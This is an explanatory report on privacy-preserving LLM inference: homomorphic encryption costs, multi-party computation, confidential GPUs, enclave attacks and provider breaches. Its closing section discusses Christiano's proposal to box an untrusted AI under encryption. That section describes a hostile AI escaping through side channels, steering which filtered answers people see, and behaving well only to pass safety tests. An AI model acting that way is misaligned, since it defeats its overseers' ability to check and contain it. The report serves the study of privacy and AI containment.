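Suppose FHE on a CPU is 100,000 times slower than plaintext. If Heracles's best speedup, 5,547 times, applied to every step of a language model, Heracles would be about 18 times slower than plaintext on a CPU, which is close to DPRIVE's target. A B200 GPU processes a Llama prompt 75 times faster than a CPU does, so Heracles would be about 1,350 times slower than plaintext on a B200.

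The result is worse for generating text. At the 823 seconds per layer that Yu and colleagues estimate for a CPU with a simple cache, each new token of Llama 3 8B takes over seven hours. Dividing by 5,547 gives

**823 s × 32 / 5,547 ≈ 4.7 seconds per token.**

That is about 590 times longer than a single user waits on an H100 in plaintext. If a Heracles card cost as much per hour as an H100, the overhead factor would be about 45,000. Bel-0 already uses 4.7 GPU-seconds per token, so even on these generous assumptions, Heracles would only match a B200 running Belfort's software. Better software would also help Heracles, but its best speedup on a single operation is unlikely to hold for a whole model.

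WHET's simulated advantage is more promising because it is measured against a B200. If a real chip cut Bel-0's cost by a factor of 15, the overhead factor would fall from at least 58,000 to about 3,800. WHET is also much smaller than a B200 and has less memory, so it might rent for less. If it rented for a quarter of the B200's price, the factor would be around 950.

Belfort's target for 2029 is easier to meet than it appears from these figures, because a company's own machine is often idle. At $2.80 per hour, an H100 costs about $2,000 a month whether or not anyone uses it. In that time it could produce almost 25 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B. At Belfort's projected 2027 price of $357 per million tokens, the same money would buy 5.7 million encrypted tokens. If a dedicated chip cut that price by another factor of 15, to about $23, it would buy 88 million. The encrypted service would then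 be cheaper for any company that used less than about 0.4% of its H100's capacity.

A company with so little work wouldn't need an H100, though, because Llama 3.1 8B also runs on a desktop graphics card. A $3,000 card that lasts three years costs $83 a month before electricity and maintenance. At $23 per million, the same money would buy about 3.6 million encrypted tokens, or 36,000 short answers. Belfort could therefore plausibly reach its target for customers with light or irregular use, if its 2027 price estimate holds and its chip performs as well as the best simulations. For a company that keeps its hardware busy, encrypted inference would still cost hundreds or thousands of times more than unencrypted inference.

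## Splitting the computation among servers that do not collude

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids the large ciphertexts that make homomorphic encryption slow. Each server's share of a value is an ordinary 64-bit number, which a graphics card can process quickly. But the servers have to send each other a lot of data, and they must not pool their shares.

### Multiplying numbers that neither server knows

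Suppose a user wants servers A and B to compute with the numbers 7 and 6 without learning either. To keep the figures short, the example uses arithmetic modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The user splits 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, and 6 into 81 and 25.

The servers can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. A adds its shares and gets 33, B adds its shares and gets 80, and the two results add up to 113, which is 13 modulo 100.

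Multiplication takes preparation. Before the user's numbers arrive, someone picks two random numbers, multiplies them, and gives each server a share of each number and of their product. Cryptographers call these three numbers a Beaver triple, which in this example is 3, 4 and 12.

| Number | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 52 | 55 |
| y = 6 | 81 | 25 |
| a = 3 | 90 | 13 |
| b = 4 | 41 | 63 |
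| c = a × b = 12 | 67 | 45 |

The servers then multiply x by y as follows:

- Each server computes its shares of x − a and y − b. A gets 62 and 40, and B gets 42 and 62.
- They exchange these shares and add them up, so both learn that x − a = 4 and y − b = 2.
- A computes 67 + 4 × 41 + 2 × 90 + 4 × 2 = 419 and keeps 19.
- B computes 45 + 4 × 63 + 2 × 13 = 323 and keeps 23.

The new shares add up to 42, which is 7 × 6. The method relies on the identity

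**x × y = c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b)**

where only one server adds the last term. Learning that x − a is 4 tells the servers nothing about x, because a could be any number from 0 to 99. But each triple works only once. If the servers used the same a to hide a second number, they could work out the difference between that number and x.

The same method multiplies whole matrices with a single exchange of messages. If the weights are public, as Llama's are, the servers can skip this exchange, because each can multiply its own shares by the weights. Rescaling the results afterwards takes some extra work, since the servers store fractions as whole numbers times a scaling factor. Even so, the matrix products that dominate an encrypted run of Llama are easier to compute with MPC than the model's other operations.

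### Why softmax and activation functions are harder

A server's share of a number doesn't reveal the number's size or sign, so the servers need a separate protocol to compare two numbers. Running a model requires many such comparisons.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, describe how three servers can compute softmax. The servers find the largest attention score and subtract it from all the others, so that no score is above zero. They treat the exponential of anything below −14 as zero and approximate the rest with

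**exp(x) ≈ (1 + x / 32)^32**

For x = −1, this approximation gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. The servers reach the 32nd power by squaring five times, and each squaring needs another exchange of messages. Then they add the exponentials, compute the reciprocal of the sum and multiply each exponential by it.

The servers approximate GELU, an activation function similar to Llama's SiLU, in four pieces: zero below −4, one polynomial from −4 to −1.95, another from −1.95 to 3, and x itself above 3. They compute all four pieces for every number, then multiply each result by a secret 0 or 1 so that only the correct one remains.

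Because the servers can make comparisons, each polynomial only has to fit a short range. The outliers that force CKKS programs to use high-degree polynomials therefore cause much less trouble. However, the servers spend time waiting, because most of these steps can't begin until the previous one is finished. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an MPC system that spent over 85% of its time on such functions.

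Newer systems avoid many of these messages with function secret sharing. A dealer, a party that prepares random material in advance, gives each server a key for every comparison. The servers reveal the number being compared with a random mask added. Each server then applies its key to the masked number to get a share of the answer, with no further messages. Like triples, each key can be used only once.

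*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduces most such functions to two lookups of this kind. One makes all the comparisons, and the other fetches the coefficients of the right polynomial. On BERT-Base, softmax takes 160 milliseconds with this method, compared with 356 in Sigma, the leading earlier system. The functions and rescaling steps it targets still take 42% of the total time, down from 56%.

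### From PUMA to FuseFSS

PUMA was the first MPC system to run a model of LLaMA-7B's size. Dong and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, used three servers with 1 TB of memory each, connected by a local network with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds. They split every number into three shares and gave each server two of them. This lets the servers multiply without triples, but any two servers can reconstruct every number. Storing two shares also means that each weight takes 16 bytes on every server instead of the usual 2, or about 110 GB per server for the whole model.

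PUMA ran LLaMA-7B somewhat faster than the "five minutes" in the paper's title. After a prompt of 8 tokens, the first output token took 200 seconds and the second took another 164. The servers sent 2.1 GB to produce the second token. In the paper's example, PUMA generated the same text as the plaintext model, and for three sizes of GPT-2 its perplexity was within 0.02 of the original.

Sigma followed in 2024, using two servers, a dealer and GPUs to run a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 38 seconds per token. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that this took 19 GB of traffic and 419 GB of one-time keys, and that the 38 seconds don't include preparing the keys.

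FuseFSS is the newest of these systems. On two workstation GPUs, one for each server, it runs Llama 3.1 8B on 16 tokens in 6.2 seconds and on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds. Sigma takes 12.5 seconds for 64 tokens on the same hardware. In accuracy tests on smaller models, FuseFSS scored within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary inference.

Ma and colleagues may have calculated some of the Llama 3.1 8B figures rather than measured them. For both systems, going from 32 to 64 tokens adds exactly twice as much running time, key size and key-generation time as going from 16 to 32, and real measurements are rarely that regular. The general speed is probably right, because their results for the older LLaMA-7B don't have this pattern and are similar, at 8.9 seconds for 64 tokens.

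| System | Parties | Model | Time per token | Data sent per token | One-time keys per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | 3 servers | LLaMA-7B | 164 s | 2.1 GB | None |
| Sigma, 2024 | 2 servers and a dealer | Llama 2 13B | 38 s | 19 GB | 419 GB |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | User and server | LLaMA-7B | 832 s | 5.6 GB | None |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | 2 servers and a dealer | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2–10.6 s | Not reported | 83–160 GB |

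These rows are only roughly comparable. BumbleBee, for example, runs on CPUs and combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems for private inference and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had been tested on the same thing under the same assumptions.

The largest conventional model in this field has had 13 billion parameters since 2024. CryptoMoE runs a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion parameters per token. FLUTE reaches 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the computation.

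MPC is no longer the faster option at this size, since Bel-0 needs only 0.59 seconds per token under homomorphic encryption. Bel-0 uses eight GPUs to FuseFSS's two, but it still comes out ahead in GPU time, with 4.7 GPU-seconds per token compared with 12 to 21. (The GPUs are different, so this comparison is rough too.)

### What the network adds

FuseFSS's times also assume an unusually good connection. Its two GPUs apparently sat in the same machine. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-Base there, but they project 3.36 seconds over a local network and 9.94 over a longer link. Their formula is essentially

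**total time = computing time + data / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip delay**

where a round is one exchange of messages that the servers must finish before they can continue.

The table shows how long the traffic would take to transfer over two links that Das and colleagues use, a 9.4 gigabit-per-second data-centre link and a 100 megabit-per-second wide-area link. The times exclude computation and network delays.

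| Data for one token | 9.4 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2.1 GB | 1.8 seconds | 2.8 minutes |
| BumbleBee, 5.6 GB | 4.8 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Sigma, 19 GB | 16 seconds | 25 minutes |
| FuseFSS's keys, 160 GB | 2.3 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Sigma's keys, 419 GB | 6 minutes | 9 hours |

The keys don't depend on the prompt, so the dealer can send them overnight. But the servers have to store them in the meantime, and each pass through the model uses up a new set. Even at 83 GB per token, the lowest figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a 100-token answer would use about 8 TB of keys.

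Two companies in different places could rent a connection with much more bandwidth. *Beyond Latency* (2026), a comparison of MPC and homomorphic encryption, considers wide-area links from 70 MB to 50 GB per second. All of them have a round-trip delay of 70 milliseconds, because extra bandwidth doesn't make signals travel faster.

That delay is a serious problem for language models. The projections for BERT-Base imply about 1,115 rounds, or 93 for each of its 12 layers. If Llama 3.1 8B needs as many per layer, its 32 layers take about 3,000 rounds. These rounds add 1.5 seconds per token on a local network with a delay of half a millisecond, and three and a half minutes if the delay is 70 milliseconds. More bandwidth would not shorten this wait. The servers could lower the cost per token by handling many users' messages in the same rounds, but each user would still wait as long.

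Larger models need more time, traffic and key storage. Das and colleagues extrapolate Sigma to 405 billion parameters and get 384 seconds, 188 GB of traffic and 4.9 TB of keys per token. At that speed, a 50,000-token answer would take over seven months. This is a long way to extrapolate from 13 billion parameters, but even if the estimate is several times too high, the answer would still take weeks.

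### Who the servers could be

The non-collusion assumption requires operators who won't share data with each other, even though nobody else would notice if they did. They could run the protocol correctly, send the user a correct answer and then combine their records to recover the user's data. The data could also be exposed years later if both operators kept their shares and one company bought the other, or if a hacker or a court obtained both sets.

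The servers' operators need to be separate organizations with separately controlled hardware. Renting both servers from the same cloud company would not keep the user's data private from that company if it can read both machines' memory. The operators could place their machines in the same building to avoid the 70-millisecond delay, but then whoever runs the building would have physical access to both.

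In Sigma and FuseFSS, the dealer is a further risk because it knows the masks and both servers see the masked numbers. A dealer that colludes with either server can recover the user's data, so a "two-server" system depends on three parties. Li and colleagues mention designs in which the user acts as the dealer. This removes the risk, but with FuseFSS the user would have to generate and upload 83 to 160 GB for every token.

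The user can also be one of the computing parties, as in BumbleBee. Users have no reason to collude against themselves, so this needs no trust in a second company. But for every token, the user's computer has to do its share of the work and exchange 5.6 GB with the server. Over a 100 megabit per second connection, the transfer alone would take over 12 hours for a 100-token answer. A hospital with its own data centre might manage that, but it could also run an open-weight model there. The arrangement makes more sense when the developer wants to keep the weights secret.

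Adding servers makes it harder for all of them to collude. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests protocols with 11 to 63 parties. But more parties also mean more work. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network ran roughly four times slower with four parties than with two, even without any network traffic.

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 also assume that the servers follow the protocol, and only four protect against servers that deviate from it.

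Using several operators is also expensive because each must process the whole model on its own hardware. If FuseFSS's two GPUs rented for $2.80 per hour each, like an H100, a million tokens would cost between $9,700 and $16,500, an overhead factor of roughly 120,000 to 200,000. Workstation GPUs probably rent for less, but the estimate excludes the network and the dealer, which needs another 4 to 7 seconds to generate the keys for each token. Every operator also has to stay online, since with two servers a failure at either one stops the service.

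### Showing the servers shuffled values

Softmax and similar functions cause most of the delay, so several researchers have tried to compute them outside the protocol. One server receives the intermediate values in plaintext but in a random order, computes the function, and returns the results, which the other party puts back in order.

This is much faster. *PermLLM* (2024) reports about 3 seconds per token for the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM-6B over a wide-area network. The shuffling also looks safe at first, because the number of possible orders for a list of 4,096 numbers has about 13,000 digits. *CENTAUR* (2024), which presents another such scheme, noted that nobody had yet broken shuffled values from a language model.

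In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues recovered prompts almost perfectly from intermediate values, even when those values were shuffled. Their preprint *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) covers the schemes PermLLM, Centaur and STIP. They tested these schemes' types of shuffling on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens in each setting.

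Against the shuffling in PermLLM, the strongest in the reported results, the attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the prompts without error, depending on the model and layer. Many of the remaining prompts were partly readable. Adding random noise to the values didn't reliably prevent the attack either.

Shuffling hides where each value belongs but leaves the values unchanged, and those are distinctive enough to identify the text, however many orders are possible. The attack requires the model's weights, which a server normally has when the model is open. In STIP and Centaur, the server has only a disguised version of the weights, but Thomas and colleagues explain why that doesn't prevent the attack.

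Keeping part of the model on the user's machine doesn't adequately protect the user's text either. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) tested a system that runs some layers locally and sends the intermediate values to a cloud GPU without shuffling them. An attacker could recover about 59% of the tokens with two local layers and 35% with eight, and even 35% is far too much of a medical record to reveal.

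Thomas and colleagues propose a defence called Cascade, which divides the prompt's tokens among several parties. Each party sees ordinary intermediate values, but only for some of the tokens, so it lacks the context needed to reconstruct the rest. This avoids most of the cryptography and should be far more efficient than full MPC. They found it secure against their own attack and earlier ones. But users still have to trust the parties not to collude, and Cascade doesn't hide the data as completely as secret sharing does. Resistance to known attacks is also weak evidence of security, since shuffling had also resisted the known attacks only a year earlier.

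## Sealed hardware: confidential GPUs and the services built on them

An enclave runs the model with ordinary arithmetic in a sealed part of the chip, so it needs neither huge ciphertexts nor constant messages between servers. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to hide prompts from a cloud provider. It concludes that enclaves already allow private inference on a large scale, and it treats FHE as a long-term goal.

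### From phone to answer

Sealing a server means protecting both its main processor (CPU), which prepares the work, and its GPU, which does most of it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The serving software runs in a virtual machine, and an Intel CPU encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never gets. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. It encrypts everything that travels between CPU and GPU, and on Blackwell chips such as the B200 it also encrypts the traffic between GPUs. The memory of an H100, from the older Hopper generation, sits inside the chip's package, and NVIDIA blocks outside access to it instead of encrypting it.

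Suppose a doctor's phone sends a patient's history to such a server:

1. When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
2. Before sending anything, the phone fetches the attestation, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the service's code.
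3. The phone encrypts the history with a key that only the enclave can unlock. Any relay or reseller on the way sees only ciphertext.
4. A small program in the enclave decrypts the history and hands it to the model server, which passes it to the GPU over the encrypted link.
5. The GPU runs the model as usual, often in a batch with other users' requests.
6. The enclave encrypts the answer with a key that only the phone can unlock.

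Some services also keep public logs of their attestations and code changes. Miller (2026) points out in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that auditors can later use these logs to check what ran on a given day.

Unlike FHE, attestation can also let the user verify that the server ran the right model, even when the weights are secret. To do this, the attested program compares the weights with a published fingerprint. As with FHE, the operator still sees when a request arrives and roughly how long it is.

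### Measured overhead

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that confidential mode cut H100 throughput by 4 to 8%. Other reported losses range from almost nothing to 39%. The table combines Asad and Grunseid's B200 results with two H100 results from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

| GPUs | Model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
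|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | – | 17.7% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 21.1% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7–2.8% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Patched software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
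| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched software, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched software, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures, but their method is sound. They ran each pair of tests on the same machine and changed only whether confidential mode was on. They also published their bad results.

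Lower throughput raises the cost per token. Llama 3.1 8B costs about 8.3 cents per million tokens on a full H100. A 3% loss would raise that to 8.6 cents, a 21% loss to 10.5 cents, and a 39% loss, the worst in the table, to 13.6 cents. By comparison, Bel-0's encrypted tokens cost at least $4,810 per million.

### Why the cost is mostly in moving data

Confidential mode barely slows down the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the delay comes from the encrypted links.

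The CPU tells the GPU what to do through a long series of small commands. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with eight requests at once, each decoding step took about 185 commands:

**185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds**

The whole step took only 4.5 milliseconds in ordinary mode, so throughput fell by a third. With a larger batch, each step takes longer but needs about the same number of commands, so Asad and Grunseid expect the delay to shrink towards 15% of the step at the batch sizes a busy service would use.

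Better software can remove most of the slowdown. A server can record all the commands of a step once and then replay them with a single command. In an artificial test that imitated a language model, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Qwen3-8B lost up to 39% for a related reason. After each step, the CPU has to fetch the tokens the GPU has chosen. Servers normally do this while the GPU is already working on the next step, but in confidential mode the standard software makes the GPU wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which restored the normal speed. Nemotron lost little even without the patch because its design prevents this overlap in ordinary mode too.

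Larger models generally lose less performance on a single GPU, because each command starts more arithmetic and the fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the time. A long prompt or a large batch has the same effect, as *EnclaveX* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1 8B on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the much smaller Mistral-7B, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights per token, so the GPU probably does less work per command than it does for Mistral.

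Models that need several GPUs have another overhead, which better software can't remove. A common way to divide a model gives each GPU a piece of every layer, so the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer. Encryption takes about 10% of the bandwidth for this traffic. This matters most while the server processes the prompt, when the GPUs exchange results for many tokens at once. MiniMax-M2.7 therefore lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers but 1.1% in a single run with 2,048-token answers (nearer 3% in repeated runs). Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

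Longer prompts can increase or reduce the loss. When two GPUs shared each attention layer of MiniMax-M2.7, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, which ran with a complete copy of the attention layers on every GPU, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

These results make enclaves practical for frontier-size models. Beam, which has 501 billion weights, would fit on eight B200s. If a 50,000-token answer costs 21 cents in plaintext, a 3% loss of throughput adds less than a cent, whereas FHE would raise the price to thousands of dollars.

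The main uncertainty is how confidential mode affects services that span several machines. It stops GPUs from sending data directly to the network card, so the data has to go through the CPU. Many large services read prompts on one machine and generate answers on another, which requires moving the KV cache between them quickly. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode but didn't measure it.

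### Why a promise may not be enough

A contract doesn't reduce throughput. OpenAI offers some business customers "zero data retention", which means it doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists one exception: the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review, because the law requires it to report them.

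The privacy of customers without such a contract depends on what the provider stores and who can demand it. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times obtained an order for 20 million user chats, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Zero retention would leave the provider with nothing to hand over under a court order, but it wouldn't stop someone from reading the prompts while the machine processes them.

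The security company Dragos tested this in 2026 by sending two million prompts containing bait to AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The bait included login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Each piece appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used a key revealed which prompt they had read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

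Intruders had broken into at least three providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that none of the three knew until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Intermediaries also read prompts, including some whose senders had asked for zero retention, and passed them to companies that should never have received them.

OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems. A customer who had chosen a provider for its privacy policy would have had no way to notice the leak.

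### The services in use

Apple started Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the software for its servers and records it in a public log, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers can run the software on their own computers to look for flaws. The original design used only Apple's own chips.

That changed in 2026. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reports that the service now runs Apple Foundation Models, which Apple developed with Google using the technology behind Gemini. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) adds that the new Siri uses a custom Gemini model on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that some features also use Google's servers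 and that Apple notifies users of this. Users of those features have to trust more companies than they did in 2024, when Apple made the chips and software and ran the servers.

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Google first used it for Pixel phone features, such as summaries of recordings. Google published a technical description and had the security firm NCC Group review the system. Meta offers a similar service for AI features in WhatsApp.

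OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service runs the company's most powerful models on attested hardware. OpenAI has not set a date for a general release or published a price. The company says it is still adding the confidential hardware that a much wider release would need.

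OpenAI's system includes a companion program, Private Safety Processing, that scans prompts for signs of misuse, including patterns that only show up across several requests. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of an alert but not the text. Customers therefore have to trust that the program reports only what OpenAI has described.

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but its newest privacy product protects only stored data, not data a machine can read while running the model. Customers keep their stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys and receive automatic alerts directly, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026).

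Smaller companies such as Phala and NEAR AI run open-weight models in enclaves. Outsiders can read much of their source code and compare it with the attestations. By Miller's figures, OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until November 11. By comparison, Bel-0's eight GPUs generate about 147,000 tokens a day.

### Attacks with access to the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat its enclaves. Battering RAM and WireTap used a small device placed between the processor and an older type of memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50. TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer memory in current servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves.

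The most damaging keys were those that sign attestations. An operator with such a key can make an ordinary machine look like an enclave, so the phone's checks succeed and the phone sends its prompt to a machine where the operator can read everything. TEE.fail showed that forged attestations also undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The attack didn't need to tap the GPU's own memory, because the GPU relies on the enclave on the CPU.

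Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks. That is a reasonable limit if the threat is a hacker on the network or another customer of the same cloud. Critics answer that enclaves are sold as protection from the machine's operator, who has physical access to it. Attestation doesn't prove where the server is, so a user can't tell whether it is in a guarded data centre.

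In practice, users have to trust the operator to secure the building and supervise its staff. This is still easier than trusting everyone who can log in to the servers, because an employee who wanted to copy prompts would need to open a machine and install equipment unnoticed. Apple also tries to prevent attackers from directing a particular person's requests to a chosen server, so that tampering with one machine would expose only a random sample of requests.

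Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program uses. Yaluhin found that none of the enclave-based schemes in his survey addressed these leaks. NVIDIA restricts precise timers and performance-measuring tools in confidential mode for this reason, which makes some of these attacks harder.

### Attacks through the software

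The break-ins reported in November 2026 didn't require physical access to a server. Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed, although Phala runs all its models in enclaves. The affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring system outside the enclave. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

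NEAR AI's enclave was working, but the software inside it had a flaw. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker combined this flaw with another to run malicious code inside the enclave. The barrier that keeps prompts from the operator does not protect them from code running inside the enclave. Attestation was little help because it shows which program the machine loaded, not whether that program is safe.

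Auditors can find such flaws in advance, but few are looking for them. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these two services, done in 2025. Volunteers at a company called teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July. In August they noticed that one of its controls had no password, but they missed the two steps that turned this into a break-in.

Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw at Venice, which resells private inference. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted request, so an insider at Venice could have used the company's servers to swap in their own key and read the answers, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

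These failures are easier to fix than physical attacks. A phone can refuse to connect to a server in developer mode, and a service can put the answer's key inside the encrypted request. Large companies can also pay for audits that volunteers can't match. But each fix requires new code that someone must also examine.

### Protecting the weights from the host

A developer that rents machines may want to hide its model from the machines' owner. Under FHE, hiding the model adds a lot of computation. An enclave protects the weights in the same way as the prompts, without slowing the model further once it is running.

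The developer stores the weights on the rented machine in encrypted form and keeps the key on its own server. When the machine starts, it sends an attestation to that server. If the fingerprint is right, the server releases the key to the enclave, which decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU. Loading takes longer than usual because the encrypted link is slower. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it carried 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, loading Llama 3.1 8B takes about five seconds instead of a third of a second each time the machine starts.

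This stops an administrator from copying the file, and it limits what a hacker can take from the host's other systems. It is much weaker against a host willing to open its own machines. A host with a stolen attestation key could get the developer's server to send the key for the weights to an unprotected computer.

Weights are also a more attractive target than prompts. Tampering with one server exposes only the prompts that reach it, and the exposure ends when the operator discovers the tampering. But every server has the same weights, so tampering with any one of them can give the attacker the whole model, and the developer can't take it back. A developer that rents confidential GPUs for its best model therefore still needs a host it trusts with the hardware.

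## Encrypted training and the proposal to box a dangerous AI

In a private chatbot, encryption protects the user's text from whoever runs the machine. In 2010, Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed using encryption to contain an untrusted AI instead. The AI would run under homomorphic encryption, so that it couldn't affect anything outside until its output had passed a check.

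### Running an AI that nobody trusts

Christiano imagines a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal may be clever enough to design an AI that people could prove to be safe, but it may also be hostile. The developers would proceed as follows:

1. They create a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key for decrypting. The private key stays on a separate machine, well away from Hal.
2. They encrypt Hal's code and any information Hal might need.
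3. A computer runs the encrypted code for a fixed time. Everything Hal produces is encrypted as well.
4. They destroy Hal.
5. Still under encryption, a checking program tests whether Hal's output is a provably safe AI. The result is a single encrypted bit, and the developers decrypt only that.
6. If the bit is 0, they stop. If it is 1, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it outputs.

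Homomorphic encryption normally hides the data and leaves the program readable. Christiano proposes hiding Hal's code too, by treating it as data for an interpreter, a general program that runs other programs. A language model's weights are data, so encryption hides them and leaves only the model's design readable.

The box also covers escape routes nobody has thought of. Suppose Hal could make the computer do something detectable, such as give off an unusual radio signal, that it wouldn't do while running a harmless program of the same size. An observer without the key could then tell an encryption of Hal from an encryption of the harmless program, which good encryption is supposed to make infeasible.

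This argument doesn't cover the machine that holds the private key. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that an American cipher machine, the 131-B2, gave off radio pulses that revealed the message, even though the cipher was unbreakable. Christiano worried about the same kind of leak and suggested handling the key on a quantum computer or destroying it.

The check is harder to defend than the encryption. In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thought it very unlikely that people could verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that the checking program only has to verify a proof that Hal supplies, which is usually much easier than finding one. He also pointed out that the box works for any problem whose solution a program can check, such as finding a short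 formula that predicts some physical data.

A sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), compares the boxed AI to a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter. The AI keeps some influence despite the filter, because if many answers would pass, it still chooses which of them people see.

### Encrypting the training as well

Training a model involves running it over and over, so a developer who boxes only the finished model has already run earlier versions of it without encryption. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong later retitled *FHE Can't Save Us*, therefore considers having the server both train the model and test its safety under encryption. If the model passes, the developers decrypt it. If it fails, the server deletes it and sends the developers only a 0.

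This version relies much more on the check than Christiano's does, because it ends by decrypting the AI itself rather than only its output. According to the 2024 post, a model could behave well just to pass the tests. A stricter version would require the AI to produce a safe copy of itself, or would have a verifier compare the AI with a formal definition of safety. The post leaves open whether anyone can write such a definition.

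The developers would also have to train the model without seeing its progress. They normally watch its error rate and step in when something goes wrong. They could decrypt the error rate now and then, but every number they decrypt gives the AI a small channel to the outside.

### Who holds the key, and what obfuscation would add

| | Private chatbot | Christiano's box | Encrypted training |
|---|---|---|---|
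| Who holds the key | The user | The developers, on a separate machine | The developers, or several organizations together |
| What is encrypted | The prompt and everything computed from it | The AI, its information and its output | The training data, the weights and the safety tests |
| What gets decrypted | Every answer | One bit, then an approved output | One bit, then an approved model |
| What the encryption guards against | The machine's owner | The AI | The AI |

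The mathematics doesn't stop the developers from using their key on an output that failed. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that they might do so out of curiosity. The box therefore needs a key that only works on approved outputs.

Program obfuscation could provide a way to decrypt only the outputs that pass a check. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that people can run it but can't work out what happens inside. The developers would write a short program that checks an encrypted output and decrypts it only if it passes. They would build the private key into this program, obfuscate the program and destroy all other copies of the key. Homomorphic encryption can't do this alone, because its results always come out encrypted and somebody has to hold a key to read them.

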